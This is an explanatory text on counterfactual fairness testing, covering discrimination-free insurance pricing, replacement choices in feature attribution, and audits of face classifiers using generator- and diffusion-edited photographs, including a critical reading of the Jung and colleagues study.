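The new prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 expected claims. The insurer can spread the shortfall equally, scale up every price, or choose a different P*. In this example, a P* that raises the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% removes the shortfall. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the population's own distribution the most natural choice for P*, while *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also allows "another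 socially justified prior". *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) calculates an optimal set of weights instead. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) uses the population's weights and finds that other fairness methods often produce biased models even when the training data contain no discrimination.

These methods do not make a predictor counterfactually fair. In the court example, a 27-point gap remains because more Black defendants have records. The methods therefore suit someone who accepts criminal records as a resolving variable.

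The race version of the car insurance example is worse. The model with race predicts X − A. Averaging over race turns this into X − 0.5, which changes by 1 when a driver's race changes, while the predictor that never used race changes by only 0.8. Averaging removes the correction that made X − A fair. Lindholm and colleagues show that their price equals the expected cost under do(X = x), but only if no hidden variable influences both the features and the claims. This example violates that condition because aggressiveness influences both.

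### Combinations that do not occur in the data

Changing one input while keeping the rest fixed can describe a person who does not exist. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an education category called "girls college degree". The data contain no men with this degree, so an insurer cannot use them to estimate what such a man would cost. The insurer could set P* to count only women, but that fails if there is also a boys' college. It could instead drop education from the model, or assume that gender changes costs by the same percentage in every education category, though no data could test that assumption for these colleges.

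Rare combinations cause a milder version of the problem. In the smoking example, the rate for male smokers is based on only four claims but gets 55% of the weight in the smokers' price. Two more such claims would have raised that price from 0.200 to 0.246.

A tester can use a person's other inputs to estimate the probability that they would have the reference value, and flag anyone for whom it is very low. The tester can also measure the distance to the most similar real record that has the reference value. Neither check works for a random anchor or a mean that nobody has, because no real record contains such a value. In that case the tester can retrain the classifier several times. If the retrained versions give similar predictions for real records but different predictions for altered ones, the data do not determine the predictions for the altered records. A prediction outside the range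 that any real proxy value produces, such as the 1.8% above, is also a warning.

The tester should report results with and without the flagged people. In a segregated city, nearly everyone may be flagged, so excluding them entirely could hide the reliance that matters most.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

Conditional replacement avoids unrealistic inputs by drawing the replacement only from people with the same other inputs, while marginal replacement draws from the whole population. Of the two insurance formulas, the marginal one averages over all customers and gives gender an effect of 0.041 for a woman who smokes, while the conditional one averages over smokers and gives 0.011. If every smoker were a woman, the conditional effect would be zero however heavily the model used gender, because the replacement would always equal her own value.

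Researchers have argued over this choice in feature attribution, which divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP, a popular tool by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, uses Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Their theory used conditional replacement, but their software approximated it with marginal replacement. Kjersti Aas and colleagues then tried to approximate the conditional version more accurately. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) replied in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the theory itself should have used marginal replacement.

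Their main example has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a model that returns X₁ and ignores X₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above average. Under conditional replacement, learning X₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and learning it after X₁ adds nothing. X₂ therefore gets an average credit of 0.25, the same as X₁. Marginal replacement gives X₂ no credit. If X₁ is the neighbourhood and X₂ is race in a completely segregated city, the conditional method gives race half the credit even though the model ignores race.

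Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output regardless of how the features affect one another in the world, so changing one input should not change the distribution of the others. They also report smaller errors for marginal replacement in experiments with linear models. This is weak evidence, because they define the correct answer as each coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is what marginal replacement gives in a linear model.

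Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi objected that averaging can give two inputs different credit even when the model adds them and both have the same value. Janzing and colleagues answer that the input further from its average should get more credit. This is reasonable, but the credit then depends on the population as well as the model.

The weakness of marginal replacement is that it uses inputs that never occur, such as X₁ = 1 with X₂ = 0. A model that returns X₂ would match one that returns X₁ on every real record, so retraining could move all the credit from neighbourhood (X₁) to race (X₂). Later proposals, including the asymmetric and causal Shapley values cited in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), use causal knowledge about the features. Marginal replacement, with a check for unrealistic inputs, is the better choice for measuring how a particular classifier uses a proxy, because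 conditional replacement mixes that use with what the other inputs reveal about the proxy.

### What to state about the reference

A published result should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the replacement:

- the reference value or distribution, the population it came from, and the reason for choosing it
- how the tester coded the proxy, especially if the reference is zero or a mean
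- whether the tester averaged the predictions or predicted at the average
- whether the proxy was an input during training, and which other inputs stayed fixed
- signed and absolute effects for each group, and label changes in each direction with the threshold
- how many altered inputs had few or no real counterparts, and the result without them
- the result under at least one other reasonable reference.

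## Defining an intervention on an image

A tester can replace the name on a résumé and leave the rest alone, but a photograph has no such entry to replace. A classifier receives a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as a list of 49,152 numbers, none of which records the person's sex or race. The same position in the list may correspond to part of a cheek in one photograph and part of a hat in another. A developer also cannot delete the protected attribute, because clues to it appear all over the face.

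The labels come from people who look at the pictures. CelebA, a dataset used in most of the research below, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Male", "Young", "Smiling" and "Attractive". An annotator who chooses "Male" is recording an impression. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, point out that people readily call Michelangelo's *David* male, although it is a marble statue. A classifier trained on such labels predicts what an onlooker would report, so a tester who edits a photograph is changing perceived sex or perceived race. The tester still has to decide which parts of the picture to change.

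### The causal model of an image

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* describes a photograph with a causal graph in three layers.

- **Latent attributes** are the facts behind the picture: the protected attribute A, the true label Y and any other attribute G.
- **Visual parts** are what each attribute produces in the picture, written X_A, X_Y and X_G.
- **The whole picture**, X, combines the parts.

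The arrows run

A → X_A → X
Y → X_Y → X
G → X_G → X

For a classifier that predicts smiling, Y is whether the person smiles and X_Y is the shape of the mouth and eyes. A is sex, and X_A includes the jawline and any beard. G might be hair length. An intervention on A changes X_A and leaves the mouth and hair unchanged. The classifier receives only the image X, so the tester has to produce a new image in which only X_A differs.

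Arrows can also connect the latent attributes to one another. In a table, the other columns usually don't cause the recorded sex, but in a photograph, A stands for visible characteristics, which can share causes with hair length or accessories. For example, a film role might require an actor to have both a beard and long hair, so hair length can be correlated with A without being an effect of it.

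### Which features should change with sex

Suppose a photograph shows a woman with long hair, makeup and a blouse, and a classifier gives a 70% chance that she is smiling. A tester edits the photograph to make her look male, adding one kind of change at a time.

| Change added | Relation to sex | Predicted chance of a smile |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70% |
| Jawline and facial hair | Caused by it | 66% |
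| Makeup removed | Part of it by social convention | 54% |
| Hair shortened | Correlated with it | 51% |
| Blouse replaced with a man's shirt | Part of it by social convention | 50% |

The "effect of perceived sex" is 4, 16, 19 or 20 points, depending on where the tester stops.

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* lists nine features as sex characteristics: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. It treats hair length as merely correlated with sex. Most of the women in the photographs seemed to be wearing makeup, and the editing software tended to remove it when making a face more masculine. The researchers therefore told their reviewers not to reject an edit just because the makeup had changed. As a result, measurements from these images mix the effect of sex characteristics with that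 of makeup. In the example above, makeup accounts for 12 of the first 16 points.

On the constructivist view discussed earlier, makeup and clothing belong in the edit because they are part of what sex means socially. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier reacts to facial structure should leave them out. A tester can cover both cases by reporting every stage of the edit, as the table does.

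Even when sex causes a feature, the feature's counterfactual value can be undetermined. A photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she would shave if she were a man, so the counterfactual is a range of pictures, some with beards and some without.

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) edited many CelebA attributes but chose not to edit "Male". They argue that editing it would only change a cluster of features that people commonly read as signs of gender, and might imply that men and women ought to look that way. They recommend changing observable characteristics, such as a beard, instead. This makes the intervention much better defined, but anyone drawing a conclusion about sex must still decide which characteristics to combine.

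### Moving through a generator's latent space

Denton and colleagues used a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a face, while another part is trained to distinguish generated faces from real ones. The space of all possible codes is called the latent space. Their method has five steps.

1. Train a generator G that turns a code z of 128 numbers into a picture.
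2. Train an encoder that estimates the code for a given picture.
3. Encode 800 photographs that have an attribute, such as heavy makeup, and 800 that do not. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of codes.
4. Take the direction d at right angles to the boundary between them. Adding a multiple of d to a code adds makeup to the face, and subtracting it removes makeup.
5. Run the classifier f on the faces before and after, and average the difference f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)).

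One study tested a smile classifier that was right about 89% of the time. Changing a face's apparent age, makeup, hair colour or stubble could reverse the classifier's prediction even though the mouth looked nearly the same.

The method does not reliably hold other attributes fixed. Attributes are entangled when a generator cannot change one without changing another, usually because they occur together in the training photographs. Adding makeup often changed the hair too, and sometimes added or removed a beard. A large effect can therefore mean that the classifier responds to makeup or to something else that changed with it.

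Denton and colleagues also warn that the latent space does not model causes. If making a face older turns its hair grey, the generator has learned only that age and grey hair are correlated, not that either causes the other.

A tester can remove some entanglement by correcting the direction. Suppose one step along the makeup direction d also moves the face half a step along the hair-length direction h, where both have length 1. The corrected direction is

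d − 0.5h

which leaves hair length unchanged. It adds only three quarters as much makeup, so the tester has to go a third further to get the same change. This works only for attributes that someone has measured, and the longer move may change unmeasured ones more.

### Matched synthetic faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues used this correction to create sets of matched faces and compared the results with those from real photographs in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains portraits of members of six parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had used the benchmark to show that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. Their comparison is observational because they did not alter the faces.

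The experiment worked as follows.

1. People rated 5,000 random synthetic faces, and the ratings gave the directions for skin tone, hair length, gender and other attributes.
2. From each of 1,000 starting points, the researchers generated eight faces, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.
3. Five people rated each face on each of eight scales, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake it looked. The two rounds produced 520,000 ratings.
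4. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. Removing children and teenagers left 5,335.
5. They ran two gender classifiers on these faces and counted an error whenever a classifier disagreed with the human raters.

| | Parliament photographs | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Skin tone | Many more errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent effect |
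| Hair length | Too few long-haired men and short-haired, light-skinned women to tell | More errors on short-haired women, little effect for men |

A regression on the synthetic faces also found significant effects of age, facial hair and makeup, and a negligible effect of skin tone.

The likely explanation is that hair length and skin tone were correlated in the photographs. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of short-haired women and 4% of long-haired women wrong, whatever their skin tone. If 75% of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair, but only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rate is 16% for dark-skinned women and 5.6% for light-skinned women. Changing only the skin tone in the photographs would have no effect on the classifier's errors. An engineer who saw the difference in error rates might add dark-skinned women to the training data, while Balakrishnan and colleagues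 recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

The experiment is good evidence that a gap between groups can have a different cause from the apparent one, but weaker evidence that skin tone made no difference. When the generator turned dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings could help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women as women and so hide a bias against them. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may explain why long hair did not lead to more errors on men. The regression also holds makeup and facial hair fixed, so its estimate for gender leaves out any effect gender has through them. Whatever the cause, the classifiers failed more often on the dark-skinned women in the real photographs.

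Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They turned each of 100 synthetic faces into six, one for each combination of two sexes and three racial groups (white, Black and East Asian). Varying the pose, lighting, age and expression gave 10,200 faces, which they combined into 48,000 pairs. Nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person. All three recognition systems were most accurate on white faces, but the group with the most errors depended on the system and on which other attribute had changed.

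Synthetic faces have no true identity, so these human judgements are essential. But Liang and colleagues used an existing classifier to label the race and gender of the 100,000 faces from which they learned their directions. Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided this because the classifier's biases would carry over into the edits. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits can create artefacts or change other attributes, especially when they change several attributes at once.

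### Building the causal graph into the generator

A generator can instead follow a causal graph that the user supplies. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) uses neural networks for the equations of a structural causal model, then computes counterfactuals by the usual three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

For an image, abduction means inferring a short code z for the general content and a residual for each pixel. After the tester changes an attribute, the model recomputes the attributes downstream of it and regenerates the image with the same code and residuals.

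In the version they tested, each pixel of the counterfactual picture is

x + μ(z, new attributes) − μ(z, old attributes)

where μ is the value the network expects for that pixel. If a pixel in a freckle has a brightness of 120, and the network expects 150 with the old attributes and 170 with the new ones, the result is 140. The freckle is still 30 units darker than expected. A generator that returned only the expected value would give 170 and erase it.

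Pawlowski and colleagues tested the method on brain scans and on handwritten digits in which they had made thicker strokes cause brighter images. The method needs a complete causal graph and no hidden common causes. These assumptions are reasonable for the digits, whose causes the researchers chose, but nobody has such a graph for sex, makeup and hairstyle, and fashion may be a hidden common cause of makeup and hairstyle.

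*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) applies a similar method to CelebA. If the causal graph has an arrow from "Young" to "Gray Hair", making a face older also recalculates its hair colour, but changing the hair colour does not affect age. The graph leaves out "Male" because people's perceptions of gender are too inconsistent to support an unbiased graph. *Gender Slopes* (2020) tests commercial classifiers on faces edited by a network that separates the protected attribute from the rest of the face but does not model how one attribute affects another.

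They then tested a classifier that predicts whether annotators would call a face attractive. The last column below is the share of labels that changed to "attractive" minus the share that changed the other way.

| Edit | Labels changed | Net change towards "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | +1.8 points |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | +15.8 points |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | +4.1 points |
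| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | +16.4 points |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | −0.9 points |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | −0.1 points |

Brightening the whole picture changed nearly a fifth of the labels, more than any other edit in the table, but almost equally in both directions. Pale skin pushed predictions towards "attractive", and brightness alone does not explain that shift. A net change of zero does not satisfy counterfactual fairness if changes in opposite directions merely cancel, although Dash and colleagues say it does. The results for the brightened pictures come very close to this case.

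### Editing only part of the picture

A mask marks the only pixels in a picture that an editor may change. *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing* (Tan, Rajanala and colleagues, 2026) chooses those pixels with a causal graph that an algorithm learned from CelebA's labels. It changes them with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps.

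1. Search the labels for a causal graph, marking pairs of attributes that seem to share a hidden common cause.
2. Generate one version of the photograph with the target attribute strongly changed and another with a weaker change.
3. Mark the pixels where the two versions differ, but only in regions that belong to a direct cause of the target.
4. Regenerate the marked pixels and keep the rest.

Editing smiles with the graph changed an average of 1.63 labelled attributes per picture, compared with 2.94 without it. A face recognition network matched 99.9% of the edited faces to the originals.

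The graph is weakly supported. Its arrow from "Gray Hair" to "Young" appeared in only 28% of 500 repeated searches on resampled data, and its arrow from "High Cheekbones" to "Smiling" appeared in 30%. The paper also describes the age edit inconsistently. In the main text, the mask covers eyeglasses and double chins and avoids hair, but in the appendix it preserves the chin and changes hair colour.

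The first arrow makes more sense if "Young" means an annotator's impression and not actual age, where it would seem to point the wrong way, because grey hair makes people judge a face to be older but does not make anyone old. The edit then changes the cues that shape this impression, much as an experimenter changes the name on a résumé. It does not show what the same person would look like at another age, which would require changing the effects of age. Tan and colleagues describe their method as causally constrained editing, not formal counterfactual inference on pixels.

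Masks work well for features that occupy a small area, such as glasses, but less well for sex and race, because skin texture and bone structure extend across the face. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) also uses masks. It tested a model already known to be biased, and reports that the biases measured with its edited images were closer to those measured with real images than other methods' results were. That suggests the edits added little bias. But real images can also mislead, as the parliament photographs did, so a close match does not prove that the test found the right cause.

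### Attribute amplification

An edit can also exaggerate attributes that the tester did not mean to change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, called attribute amplification, in diffusion models. To edit a photograph, the model first works backwards to find the noise that would produce it. The tester then changes a label, such as sex, and the model removes the noise under the new labels.

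The change is often too weak, so testers commonly strengthen it with a technique called classifier-free guidance. This favours pictures in proportion to

p(picture) × p(labels | picture)^ω

where the weight ω is greater than 1. The labels describe the whole person, so the same weight applies to all of them. If the tester changes an old woman into an old man, guidance makes the result look more male and also older.

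For example, suppose two possible pictures are equally realistic and equally male, but the model gives the first a 60% chance of showing an old person and the second a 90% chance. With ω = 1, the second is 1.5 times as likely to be generated as the first. With ω = 3, it is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as likely. A classifier that responds to age would then change its prediction, and the tester would attribute the change to sex.

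Xia and colleagues decouple the guidance by giving each group of attributes its own weight:

p(picture) × p(sex | picture)^ω₁ × p(age | picture)^ω₂

With ω₁ = 3 and ω₂ = 1, the preference for the older-looking man falls back to 1.5 to 1, while the change of sex keeps its full strength. In experiments on faces and medical images, using separate weights reduced unwanted changes and made edits easier to reverse. Earlier work had traced amplification to fine-tuning the generator with attribute predictors, but guidance can also cause it, even if the causal graph is correct.

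Even with separate weights, the user has to decide which attributes belong together, and the formula assumes that the groups are independent given the partly noisy image. That assumption is implausible for sex and beards, so the user would have to put them in the same group or accept some error. The generator must also encode each attribute separately.

### Checks for a valid edit

A valid edit changes the intended attribute, preserves the person's identity and other attributes, and adds no artifacts that affect the classifier. The obvious check for each requirement can be misleading.

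| Requirement | Check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute changed | People rate the edited face without seeing the original | They may respond to makeup or hair instead of the intended features |
| Identity stayed the same | A face recognition network compares the two faces | An edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score |
| Other attributes stayed the same | People or classifiers label both faces, and the tester counts the differences | Nobody counts attributes that have no label, such as the earrings |
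| No artefacts affect the classifier | People rate how real the face looks | A classifier may respond to traces that people cannot see |

The tester should use the attribute people perceive in an image, even if the generator was supposed to produce a different one. In one of Balakrishnan and colleagues' image sets, raters saw a man in a picture that was supposed to show a woman. One group of people filtered the edited photographs in CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, and a second group checked the ones that remained.

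The identity check is especially awkward for race and sex. Liang and colleagues found that recognition systems rely heavily on both when judging whether two faces match, so a successful change of race may lower the identity score even if the rest of the face stays the same. Human judges are a better choice for such edits, although they also have to decide what counts as remaining the same person.

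Dash and colleagues deal with artefacts by comparing the edited face with a reconstruction, which is the original photograph passed through the same generator with its attributes unchanged. Suppose a classifier gives the original a 70% chance of smiling, the reconstruction 64% and the edited version 55%. Of the 15-point drop, 6 points come from passing the picture through the generator and 9 from the edit. This comparison does not account for artefacts that appear only when an attribute changes, so a tester should also make an edit of similar size to something irrelevant, such as the background.

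Another check is to reverse the edit and see whether the original face returns. If it doesn't, the editor lost information. Passing is only weak evidence that the edit was right, because an editor that does nothing also passes, as does one that turns the most masculine-looking woman into the least masculine-looking man and back.

A test on synthetic faces needs to be compared with a test on real ones. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic data for face recognition, finds that developers of synthetic benchmarks have run too few experiments comparing their benchmarks with real ones across several models. It also recommends repeating each evaluation on different parts of the dataset and reporting how much the results vary.

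## Testing face classifiers with edited photographs

A classifier can give the same answer after someone edits a woman's face to look male, yet still make far more mistakes about men than about women. Sangwon Jung, Sumin Yu, Sanghyuk Chun and Taesup Moon found this in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (NeurIPS 2024), one of the few audits that measure counterfactual and group fairness on the same real photographs.

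### Making the test pairs

The photographs come from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older face dataset. The classifiers predict blond hair on CelebA and smiling on LFW, and the protected attribute is perceived sex. The researchers made their test pairs in four steps.

1. They chose 720 CelebA photographs and 632 from LFW, balanced by sex and by the label to be predicted.
2. They edited each one with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions. The instruction was "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse.
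3. Five people compared every edit with its original and voted it correct or incorrect. Their guidelines covered the nine sex characteristics listed in the previous section, which the researchers had picked, with expert advice, from 20 features compiled using GPT-4o.
4. The researchers kept the pairs with at least three "correct" votes. That left 230 pairs from CelebA and 144 from LFW, which they named CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

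Reviewers rejected about two thirds of the CelebA edits, including 80% of those that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman, so women make up about two thirds of the remaining original photographs. (The LFW rejection rates, 70% for women and 69% for men, are inconsistent with the 144 pairs kept, which imply a rate of 77%.) The test therefore covers only faces that this editor handles well, and the disparity could be different for other faces.

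Newer editors also make more unwanted changes to men's faces. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) tested six of them on changes to hair, accessories and pose, and evaluated about a million images. The editors averaged 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, with the most on dark-skinned men. When asked only for a bob cut, three of the six often turned the hair brown as well, which would change the correct answer in a test of a blond-hair classifier.

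Five different people then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, sex changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling stayed the same in an average of 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. These are good results, but the check covered only those three other attributes, and reviewers saw the original photograph's labels as a guide, which may have encouraged them to agree. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) uses a wider check that also scores unrequested changes in skin tone, race and age.

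These edits also tend to remove women's makeup (see the previous section), and using a different editor might not help. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another method for editing CelebA photographs. When the method changed the "male" attribute, it left hair length alone but removed makeup, because makeup is more strongly correlated with sex than hair length is in those photographs.

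### The two measures and the main result

Counterfactual disparity is the overall switch rate described earlier, the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes. The equalized-odds gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label get the same prediction:

max over y and y′ of |P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)|

Jung and colleagues measured disparity on the edited pairs but measured the gap on the original test photographs, so mistakes in the test edits cannot affect the gap.

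They compared ordinary training with two ways of using edited photographs. Augmentation adds the edits to the training data. Counterfactual pairing penalises the squared difference between the classifier's outputs for a photograph and its edit, like the penalty described earlier for tabular data. The table gives the CelebA results, including the standard deviation of the gap over four training runs.

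| Training | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 ± 5.57 |
| Augmentation | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 ± 2.57 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 ± 1.71 |

A classifier could recognise 85% of blond women but only 38% of blond men, a gap of 47 points, and still be 95% accurate overall, because CelebA has few blond men.

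Pairing cut the disparity by three quarters but did not narrow the gap. The average gap rose by 3.9 points, but that is within the variation between training runs, so the experiment does not show that pairing widened it. The pattern was the same on LFW, where disparity fell from 18.06% to 9.20% while the gap went from 7.66 to 8.74 points.

A result in the appendix shows how a classifier can be this consistent and still treat the groups differently. The classifier trained with pairing was right on only 75.2% of the edited photographs in the CelebA pairs. Its two predictions agreed in 97.5% of pairs, so it must have been wrong about both photographs in at least 22% of them. Counterfactual disparity measures how often the edit changes the prediction, so it doesn't register the error when a classifier calls a blond man dark-haired both before and after the edit.

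### Why the gap can stay open

The proposed explanation is the attribute G in the causal graph of an image. G is correlated with sex but not caused by it, and hair length is the main example. An edit that changes only sex characteristics does not change hair length, so a classifier can depend heavily on hair length and still give the same output for both photographs in every pair.

Suppose a classifier ignores sex characteristics but recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair. If 85% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it recognises 82.5% of the women and 45% of the men. Its counterfactual disparity is zero, but its equalized-odds gap is 37.5 points.

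Theorem 4.1 in the paper puts a limit on this gap. If a classifier is exactly counterfactually fair, and G is correlated with A without being an effect of it, then for any true label y and prediction y′ the difference between the sexes is at most

Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|

The sum is over every appearance the label can have in a picture (X_Y), and the maximum is over every pair of appearances G can have (X_G and X_G′). The proof has three main steps.

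1. A counterfactually fair classifier does not respond to the visible sex characteristics, so its prediction depends only on X_Y and X_G.
2. Among people with the same true label, X_Y has the same distribution for both sexes, whatever X_G is.
3. Any remaining difference must come from X_G, so it cannot be larger than the biggest change that swapping one X_G for another could cause.

In the example, the limit is 90 − 40 = 50 points, and the actual gap is smaller, at 37.5 points, because hair length does not divide the sexes perfectly.

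The theorem is most useful when a classifier ignores G, because the limit is then zero and counterfactual fairness implies equalized odds. When the classifier uses G, the theorem allows a gap but does not imply one. For a deterministic classifier, the limit is the share of people whose label could be flipped by at least one version of G, which could be nearly everyone if G covers every possible hairstyle.

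None of this contradicts the equivalences Anthis and Veitch proved, which require that the protected attribute share no causes with the other variables. The religion version of the car insurance example also violated this condition, with the town in place of G.

Step 2 is doubtful for blond hair, though. Hair length affects how much hair colour is visible, so a classifier may miss short-haired blonds partly because their photographs show less blond hair. Smiling would be a better label for testing the theorem, since hair length does not affect how much of the mouth is visible.

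### Testing the explanation

To test whether hair length affects the classifiers' predictions, Jung and colleagues took 160 CelebA photographs, 40 for each combination of sex and hair colour, and painted on them by hand, using the hair colour to lengthen hair and the background colour to shorten it. A diffusion model called SDEdit then turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. The ordinary classifier changed its prediction for 15.27% of the photographs, and the one trained with pairing did so for 20.37%.

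The researchers think sex and hair length are both shortcuts, meaning easy clues that a network uses instead of harder evidence, and that blocking one in training makes the network rely more on the other. The result of the hair test fits this idea but supports it only weakly, because the difference is about eight photographs.

Hair length may not be the only attribute involved either. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the internal features of the network trained with pairing. These classifiers could detect hats 73% of the time, fringes 68% and hair length 65%. As with race in chest X-rays, the network does not necessarily use an attribute just because it can be decoded, but hats and fringes are at least as good candidates as hair length.

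A synthetic experiment gives much better evidence. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to predict which half of the classes a picture belongs to. Random noise stood in for sex and matched the correct answer 80% of the time. A change in contrast stood in for hair length. They called this dataset CIFAR-10B and varied how often noise and contrast went together. The results below are for the version where the two went together 80% of the time, and the last row is for a method explained in the next part.

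| Training | Disparity when noise changes | Equalized-odds gap (points) | Predictions that flip when contrast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.90% | 27.46 | 21.38% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.05% | 33.23 | 41.46% |
| Distillation | 2.85% | 7.30 | 11.66% |

Pairing taught the network to ignore the noise and nearly doubled its reliance on contrast. The gap for pairing also grew as noise and contrast became more strongly correlated. Because the researchers add the noise and contrast themselves, no image editor can accidentally change something else. The experiment shows that the mechanism is real, but not how much of the 51-point gap on CelebA it explains.

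### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Jung and colleagues adapted this method to reduce reliance on sex without increasing reliance on hair length.

1. Train an ordinary classifier as the teacher.
2. Edit every training photograph to change the person's perceived sex.
3. Run the teacher on the photograph and on its edit, and average the two sets of internal features. The average is the target for that pair.
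4. Train a student to predict the label correctly while producing the target features for both the photograph and its edit.
5. If necessary, add the pairing penalty as well.

The student's training loss is

label loss + μ × (distance from the targets) + λ × (pairing penalty)

where μ and λ set the strength of each part. Averaging cancels much of what the teacher's features say about sex, in the same way as averaging factual and counterfactual predictions does for tabular data. The rest of the target still reflects how the teacher sees hair, and an ordinary teacher relies on hair length less than a network trained with pairing does.

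On CelebA, the student had a disparity of 4.44% and a gap of 13.23 points, and 10.85% of its predictions flipped in the hair test. Its accuracy was 93.08%, about 2.5 points below ordinary training. On LFW, disparity fell to 7.94% and the gap to 1.88 points.

The choice of teacher matters, as the explanation predicts. With a teacher trained by pairing, the CelebA gap was 34.49 points. But imitation should also pass on the teacher's sensitivity to hair length, and the student was less sensitive than its teacher, 15.27% of whose predictions flipped when hair length changed. So something else in the method must also be helping.

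Other methods came close. On CelebA, a method that gives the internal features a similar distribution in both groups reached a disparity of 3.87% and a gap of 14.36 points when the edited photographs were added to its training data, with slightly higher accuracy. Reweighting the training data to balance the groups nearly halved disparity, to 5.50%, and brought the gap down to 24.21 points, with accuracy still at 95.16%. The paper's conclusion that methods designed for group fairness barely affect counterfactual disparity is therefore wrong for CelebA, though roughly right for LFW. Reweighting needs no edited photographs, so a developer without an image editor could start with it.

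Distillation also depends on good edits, because bad ones can widen the gap even when disparity barely changes. When the researchers spoiled 60% of the training pairs in CIFAR-10B, either by leaving the picture nearly unchanged or by changing its label too, disparity stayed at about 3% while the gap rose from 7.30 to 14.94 points.

### How much the audit can support

The disparity figures come from only 230 pairs of photographs, so 10.26% is about 24 changed predictions, 4.44% is about ten and 2.53% is about six. The drop from 24 to six is convincing, but pairing and distillation differ by only about four predictions.

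A more serious weakness is that InstructPix2Pix made both the training and test pairs with the same instructions. The classifiers may have learned to ignore whatever this editor does to a picture, including traces that people cannot see, and might react differently to another editor's version of the same change.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in 48 photographs of people at work, making ten versions of each to cover five racial groups and two sexes. They asked five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to guess each person's salary and education. Four of the models guessed higher salaries for the male versions, and the fifth gave nearly everyone the same answer.

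The researchers repeated the test for three of the models on 12 of the photographs, using a second editor.

| Model | Question | Occupations where both editors gave the same direction for the gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Salary | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Education | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Salary | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Education | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Salary | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Education | 100% |

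In three of the six rows, the editors agreed no more than half the time, which is no better than chance. Chen and colleagues stress that the overall spread of answers was similar with both editors. With two photographs per occupation, some of the disagreement must also be noise. Still, an audit that uses one editor provides only weak evidence of which sex a model favours.

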